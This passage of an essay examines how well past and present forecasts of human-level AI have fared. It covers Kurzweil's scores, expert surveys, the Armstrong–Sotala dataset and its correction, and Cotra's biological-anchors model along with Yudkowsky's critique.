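Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next few decades. Many had learned from the earlier failures, and the American and British governments had cut funding.

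A second boom followed in the early 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about commercial products. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned younger colleagues about inflated expectations and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. For much of the period, hardly anyone in the field was promising human-level machines, so a history in which researchers made that promise every decade and failed every time is partly wrong.

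Some researchers were sceptical even at the peak of optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth conference, wrote in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked "how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey, about four in ten computer scientists put human-level machines more than fifty years away.

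Most early papers on AI contain no opinion about how fast the field would progress. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the surviving predictions come disproportionately from optimists, and they are better evidence of what Simon, Good and Minsky believed than of what experts in general believed.

Muehlhauser also guesses that he might well have believed the optimists himself after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that this guess is hard to trust because he made it knowing how the predictions turned out.

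### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil, who expected AGI to follow from the exponential growth of computing, made an unusually large number of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* covers 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For each year, he used his judgment to predict what people would do with the extra computing power. His date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet arrived, but his predictions for 2009 can already be checked.

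Kurzweil commissioned assessments of his own record. According to one, 102 of 108 predictions were correct, and according to another, 127 of 147 were. The second figure is the source of the often repeated claim that he is 86% accurate. It includes twelve predictions that he counted as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two.

Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to mark the predictions for 2009 independently. They split them into 172 statements, gave each volunteer the list in random order, and allowed Kurzweil two extra years. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

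| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 11% |

Counting the first two rows as correct gives an accuracy of 42%. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and made ten years ahead. They are less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They would trust his trends in computing more than his personal judgement.

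A harsher independent check used the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that a popular article had cited for the 86% figure, and found only 7% correct. The checker's main complaint was that Kurzweil overstated trends to fit his theory. In 2001, for example, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. The actual rise was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

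The three scores cover somewhat different lists, so they are not directly comparable. Even so, much of the gap between 7% and 86% must come from how generously each marker read the wording. Because a track record depends on how it is marked, forecasters shouldn't mark their own predictions.

### More recent claims that have fallen due

Leading figures still make predictions with dates, often about particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2021 radiologists were still in demand, and hospitals were still training them. Hinton had based his prediction on how well neural networks were learning to read images. That is only part of a radiologist's job, so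 his advice would have been wrong even if a program had done it better.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it was writing far less than that share of the world's software. Amodei said in October that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His original prediction had no such limit, and he may have generalized too much from Anthropic, whose programmers took up AI much sooner than most. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

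An earlier claim by Amodei is harder to judge. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. One critic read this as predicting something close to AGI and thought in late 2025 that it was likely to fail. The three years ended in August 2026. Current models can probably pass as well educated for an hour, so the prediction came true as worded, but it would have failed as a date for AGI, given that Hassabis was still putting AGI two or three years away that October.

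### Confident denials

Predictions that machines would never do something, or not for a very long time, have a poor record too. Good recalled that while engineers were building the first flexible computers, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. They often said that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do. Programs that learned to play checkers soon weakened this objection.

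In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have it. Computers now translate routinely. The same year, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that no machine could equal a human mind. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. No achievement by a computer could therefore refute it, so it is useless as a forecast.

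Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, made the most substantial case. In a 1965 report for RAND, he compared AI research to alchemy and described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of language and that people rely on context and unconscious processes that the programs of the time lacked. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. Muehlhauser read the report expecting to dislike it but judged it largely right for roughly the right reasons.

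But Dreyfus went too far. When asked what researchers could do next, he answered, "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and he thought that in the long run they would need non-digital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and won the quiz show Jeopardy!, which depends on ambiguous clues.

How wrong Dreyfus was depends on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often used the term for a computer running 1960s-style programs, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols. On that reading, he was rejecting a method that researchers eventually abandoned for neural networks, which learn from examples. But those networks run on digital computers, and Dreyfus did not foresee that anyone would get around the problems he described.

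Claims that computers will not manage a task rarely come with a date, so they are harder to score than predictions of success. An exception came in 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's victory, when the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. At the time, a beginner could beat the best programs after a few months of practice. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Like Simon, Hut had judged by the programs of the day, but he overestimated the time needed by at least eighty years.

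## What collections of predictions and surveys of experts show

Writers often quote predictions that missed by decades, such as Simon's on chess and Hut's on Go, so these examples can't show how well forecasters do as a group. Some researchers have tried to find out by collecting every published prediction they could, and others by asking hundreds or thousands of experts the same questions. The best-known result from the collected predictions, that experts predict AGI no better than anyone else, came from a misread spreadsheet.

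### Ninety-five predictions turned into dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered the predictions from the literature on behalf of Yudkowsky's institute. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

People gave these dates in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone named the year with a 50% chance of arrival, he used that. He took the midpoint of a range and the median member's answer from a group of experts. A few people had predicted only a less capable machine or a superintelligent one, and he left those dates unadjusted because the list had about as many of one as of the other. Other cases needed judgement, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

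Armstrong and Sotala expected the experts to do badly because of psychological research on expertise. People become good at tasks they repeat many times with quick feedback. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts, and if experts agree about what they are looking at. Forecasting AGI has almost none of these features, and most forecasters get no feedback at all. They could partly make up for this by building models and testing them on nearer events, but a surprising number of those in the database had not done so.

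The predicted dates were widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years between some experts. Even so, about a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work sound important but too far away for the prediction to be proved wrong in mid-career. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no detectable improvement.

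They also tested a theory that AI experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. If the theory were right, older forecasters should also predict shorter waits. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found almost no correlation between age and waiting time (−0.017).

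### What the re-analysis changed

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains why the comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their date, but not who was an expert. In it, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that the date rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had treated those 62 as the experts' predictions and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the doubtful Minsky quotation, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not.

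Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI. The experts still disagreed widely, many of their predictions had still failed, and the psychological reasons for doubt still applied. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what each person did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
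|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The samples behind these percentages are small, but people trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than people outside the field. This could mean that the builders knew more, or that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the second explanation and estimates that this selection effect makes pooled predictions too early by on the order of decades.

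The comparison with failed predictions was also unsound because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains, short-range predictions fail sooner and so are overrepresented among failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions would have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions would make up half of the failures but a third of the whole list, even though nobody's habits had changed. If the failures in a real list have the same spread as the whole list, the later predictions must therefore differ from the earlier ones, which undercuts the inference that they share the same faults.

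AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that they looked much the same. This counts somewhat against the newer ones, because forecasters who always give the same wait may be ignoring what has happened in between. But they could also be reasoning consistently. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median about 23 years ahead, which would be 2003 for a forecast made in 1980 and 2033 for one made in 2010. This does assume, however, that thirty years of research revealed nothing about how hard the problem is.

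The list may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts had cut it from 95 entries to 65, mostly by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the remaining forecasts came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist group, his institute commissioned the list, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute created. Compilers with other connections might have found quite different forecasts, so the cluster around twenty years may partly reflect the habits of one social circle.

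In *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015), Katja Grace, who worked on the re-analysis, looked for the reasoning behind the dates and found only a little. She suspected that most of the predictions were close to gut reactions. She also noticed that some forecasters used "human-level AI" to mean a nearly perfect copy of a person, while others meant software that could undercut a worker on price. She still thought the predictions were somewhat informative, mainly because there was little else to go on.

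### Putting the same question to many experts

Startling predictions are more likely to be published, so surveys help by reaching people who would never publish a date of their own. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares surveys with public statements and estimates that this bias shifts the median by less than a decade.

The 1972 survey shows that published predictions can be misleading about what researchers expect. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' list gave a wait of less than 30 years, while the largest group in the survey expected to wait more than 50.

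Grace and colleagues have since run the largest series of surveys, writing to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They ask some participants when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the first three rounds. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

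| When asked | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between tasks and occupations appears in every round, though it had shrunk to 56 years by the last one. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. One possibility is that people who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case would probably lead them to give a later date.

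Another change of wording makes a large difference. The researchers asked half the participants for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers to the first version put human-level performance on every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. To get the published date of 2047, which combines both versions, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement.

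Grace and colleagues also asked participants how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years. The same survey produced estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years, depending on whether the question was about past progress, tasks or occupations. It seems unlikely that many participants had a settled view before they were asked.

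The date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT came out. But for 32 specific tasks included in both of the later surveys, such as folding laundry and translating speech, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Many of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, it's hard to see how evidence that moved the dates for specific tasks by one year could move the date for all tasks by 13. Some researchers may have thought seriously about the question for the first time.

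Expert forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for human-level machines had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060.

In the newest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from only about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from. The answers were also 21 months old when the results appeared.

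### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel in June 2025, with AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Members take more care than most people do with a questionnaire. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

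In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held the median expert's views would therefore give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. The question was about when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than its arrival.

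The institute had already misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind. In 2025 it reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose it and still be sure that most would choose something slower. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

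Other recent estimates are far earlier. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article on the poll, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews had defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than beating workers at every task. The poll was small, and 52% of those who answered thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

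### How short-range forecasts scored

None of these AGI dates can be scored yet, but many of the same people have predicted specific abilities that AI now has. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the 2016 and 2022 surveys against 32 milestones. The 2016 group looked excellent. By 2023 it had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and it had correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023.

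The experts surveyed in 2022 made very inaccurate predictions. Nine milestones came sooner than their median dates, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to play winning poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten top professionals in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

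Alexander suggests that experts choose a wait based on how hard a task sounds. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if experts kept to a fixed date and the six expected if they kept to a fixed wait. If experts always say that a task that sounds moderately hard is "about seven years away", they will be right when they happen to be asked seven years before AI can do it, so the 2016 group may have been lucky.

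Superforecasters did no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events bearing on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
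| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't explain their mistake about AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the formula.

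Forecasters who expect fast progress have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat workers at every task by 2030. They made these predictions around the start of 2025:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
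| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by a lot. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. In the tournament, too, short-range accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. A good score over one year therefore doesn't show who has the best estimate of when AGI will arrive.

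The expert panel has underestimated AI too. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hard problems on a programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five. In spring 2026 the panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

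The panel's medians also hide wide disagreement. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at about 30%.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled forecasting questions about AI, which found weak signs of a bias towards expecting too much progress. Most of the large underestimates of AI progress date from 2022 or later.

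### From past failure to present doubt

Past failed predictions of AGI can't on their own support the claim that today's dates are probably too early as well, though sceptics who use past predictions as their reference class often conclude this.

Suppose one person expects AGI in 2035 and another expects it in 2135. Both views imply that every prediction of AGI in 1978, 1994 or 2010 would fail, so those failures don't make either view more likely than the other and are evidence only about how reliable forecasters are.

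Forecasters have missed badly in both directions, so their record doesn't favour a long wait. Simon and Good were far too early. The people re-interviewed in 2019 moved their predicted date 14 years later, shortly before AI began to improve much faster than most experts expected, and the 2022 group was too late on all nine milestones that could be scored. Someone making a similar forecast should mostly widen their range, and has less reason to move the middle of it.

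The latest survey date, 2042, was 18 years away when researchers gave it. If estimates of the wait are often wrong by a factor of three either way, the range runs from six years to 54, or from about 2030 to 2078. Much of the added range is later than 2042, which partly supports the sceptic, but AGI around 2030 also becomes more plausible. The 1972 survey shows how a wide range can be useful. Most respondents were wrong, but their answers, treated as a single forecast, gave a 42% chance of no AGI within fifty years, which is what happened.

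A sceptic could use years of research, rather than predictions, as the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with little or no track record, estimates the chance of success on the next try as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of tries plus two. Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth conference without AGI, so the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance, or about 1.4%, for the next year. Applying it year after year gives a median arrival date of about 2097.

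This argument for a long wait treats 1975, when researchers had little money and very weak computers, as just as good a try as 2026. With no successes so far, the rule puts the median roughly where the total number of tries has doubled. That takes another seven decades if tries are measured in years, but it might take only a year or two if they are measured in computing power, which has grown enormously. Neither answer deserves much trust, because the date depends on what is counted as a try.

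The kinds of mistakes forecasters have made provide a better argument for a long wait before AGI. Recent forecasters expected AI to take longer to manage particular tasks than it did, while early ones overestimated what such tasks, including chess, would show about general intelligence. If that second mistake continues, AI could keep beating forecasts on test after test while AGI remains far off. Epoch AI cites the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away mainly because he doubts that test scores are a good guide to it. Whether he is right depends on what current AI still lacks, which can't be determined from a list of failed predictions.

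## Estimates that compare computers with brains

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They estimate how much computing AGI will need, then work out when somebody will be able to afford it. Nobody knows how much it will need because nobody has built it, so these forecasters use a quantity from biology, such as the amount of computing a human brain does, which they call a biological anchor. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, so most of the dispute is about whether the anchor is relevant to AGI.

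### Moravec's projection for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010. He began with the retina, which scientists understood better than the rest of the brain, and estimated that the whole brain does about ten trillion operations a second. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010.

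Moravec forecast, twenty years ahead, that computers would reach his estimate of the human brain's computing power in 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that they reached it in 2008, only two years early. But in 2010 no computer had anything like human intelligence.

In Yudkowsky's essay, a dialogue with imagined opponents, an imagined Moravec defends his date by arguing that a mistake about the brain would matter little. Computing power was growing about tenfold every three and a half years, so even a thousandfold mistake would only move the date to about 2020. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't address the main weakness, which is that Moravec had no evidence that researchers would know how to program such a machine once they had it.

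Moravec also counted only the computing needed to run a mind. That was natural in 1988, when a programmer could write a chess program and run it. Modern AI has to be trained first, which takes an enormous amount of computing. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, on the kind of computer that can run it would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out to include the computation used in training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She forecast "transformative AI", meaning software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She measured training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros).

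Cotra's main method starts from the speed of the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on about one signal a second, and a signal is worth about one FLOP, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. She also compared existing programs with animals, and judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program was about as impressive as a honeybee, which has similar computing power. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of her report, Alexander admits he has no idea what that comparison means.

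To find the cost of training a network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, Cotra used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the speed of the network. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and she put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She chose K and α from experience with earlier networks, so that KP^α gives the number of examples the network has to learn from. H is the "effective horizon", roughly the time it takes to find out whether an action worked, which is a second for a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company.

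Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. She expected networks trained on quick feedback to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service and routine programming. But evolution selected some human abilities, such as learning from a few examples, over generations, and AI might need feedback over years to acquire them. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

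She tried three other anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does from birth to about age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds. The evolution anchor is the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons, which is 10⁵ FLOP a second for each of 10²⁰ animals alive at once, over 10¹⁶ seconds. The estimate treats all animals as nematodes, tiny worms, because larger animals hardly affect the total. The genome anchor assumes a network that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

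| Anchor | Approximate training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴, which Cotra raised to about 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report.

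Several of these figures are judgements. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand because AI learns less efficiently than children, and wrote that she chose that factor "somewhat arbitrarily". The weights are also her opinion of how plausible each anchor is.

She tested the lower anchors against what AI companies had achieved. If the lifetime anchor were right, a company could quite possibly have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. If the genome anchor were right, about $2.25 million should have been enough to produce a network with a mouse's brainpower that could learn a new video game in minutes, and no such network existed. Such tests are useful, but they can only show that an anchor is too low. Nobody could have tested the evolution anchor this way, because nobody could afford 10⁴¹ FLOP.

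### From computing to dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also expected a company to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached about 1% of a large country's economy.

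These trends give a year in which each possible amount of computing becomes affordable. Cotra used the weights to average the probabilities from the different anchors. Averaging the FLOP figures would have been useless, because the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ would have outweighed the rest. The resulting median was 2052, with a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounds the forecast to about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and says it was close to her overall view in 2020.

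A simpler calculation shows how much the estimated date depends on growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the computing used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing, effective compute triples even if the amount of computing used in training stays the same.

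Suppose AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP by 2020 methods. GPT-3 used 10²³, so effective compute has to grow by twelve powers of ten. The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve powers of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 | About 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 | About 2032 |

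This illustration assumes constant growth and a single value for the requirement. In Cotra's full model, growth slows as spending approaches the most an economy can afford, and the requirement could be almost anywhere in a range of many powers of ten, so her median is later than either date.

If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate of how much is required moves the date by about five years, while using the wrong growth rate moves it by ten. The imagined Moravec was right that a forecast like this can be roughly right despite a bad estimate of the brain, but it is much more sensitive to a bad estimate of progress.

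### Yudkowsky's objection

In the subtitle of his essay, Yudkowsky calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

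A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. The brain makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at once. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse often doesn't work. A computer might therefore need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks. Yudkowsky is confident that a human-level mind could run on less computing than a brain uses, though one of his own characters calls him a hypocrite for being so sure after criticizing Moravec for overconfidence.

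He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and he thinks they focus on it for that reason, even though it doesn't determine the date by itself.

Yudkowsky used the recent history of AI to show how hard it is to predict what researchers will learn. In 2007 the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models, because nobody then knew how to get much better results by training one enormous network. Within a few years researchers had learned how, and a forecaster in 1988 could not have foreseen the method or how much computing it would need. Yudkowsky expected more changes of this size before 2050. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing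 required would halve steadily, but Yudkowsky thought this couldn't represent the invention of a different method. It seemed to imply that someone with 2006 methods could match AlphaGo by using 8 to 16 times as much computing, which he found absurd.

He also argues that people rarely get the timing of a new technology right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. Many people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He found it suspicious that Cotra's median was thirty years away, because the writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, it matched Platt's rule poorly until he dropped every prediction later than 2100, and the median wait was then 25 years.

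If the biological anchors method is worthless, it shouldn't show whether AGI will come before or after 2050. Yudkowsky has his imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy raise this objection, and he partly concedes it. He replies that biological anchors provide very little information about the date, and that he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late. He gives no median of his own but concedes that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

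### Can the estimate serve as a limit?

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report bounds the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. Cotra had estimated the cost of one crude route, training an enormous network with roughly the methods of 2020. By the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this reading, an unforeseen method would only make AGI arrive sooner, so Yudkowsky's main objection does little to weaken the report.

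The bound holds only if the crude route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and guessed that the GPT design would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Current models are far beyond GPT-4, so the guess looks wrong. The test is imperfect, though, because his guess was about the exact design and training methods of the time, and companies have since added others, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

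Karnofsky's reading also limits how the report can be used, because an upper limit of 2052 is no argument against 2030. A reader who took the report as an upper limit could not use the 10% probability it gave to arrival by 2031. Cotra treated the estimate as a central one and saw reasons why it might be too early as well as too late. Both readings are reasonable, but her defenders can't treat the report as an upper limit when its date looks too late and as a forecast when somebody proposes an earlier date.

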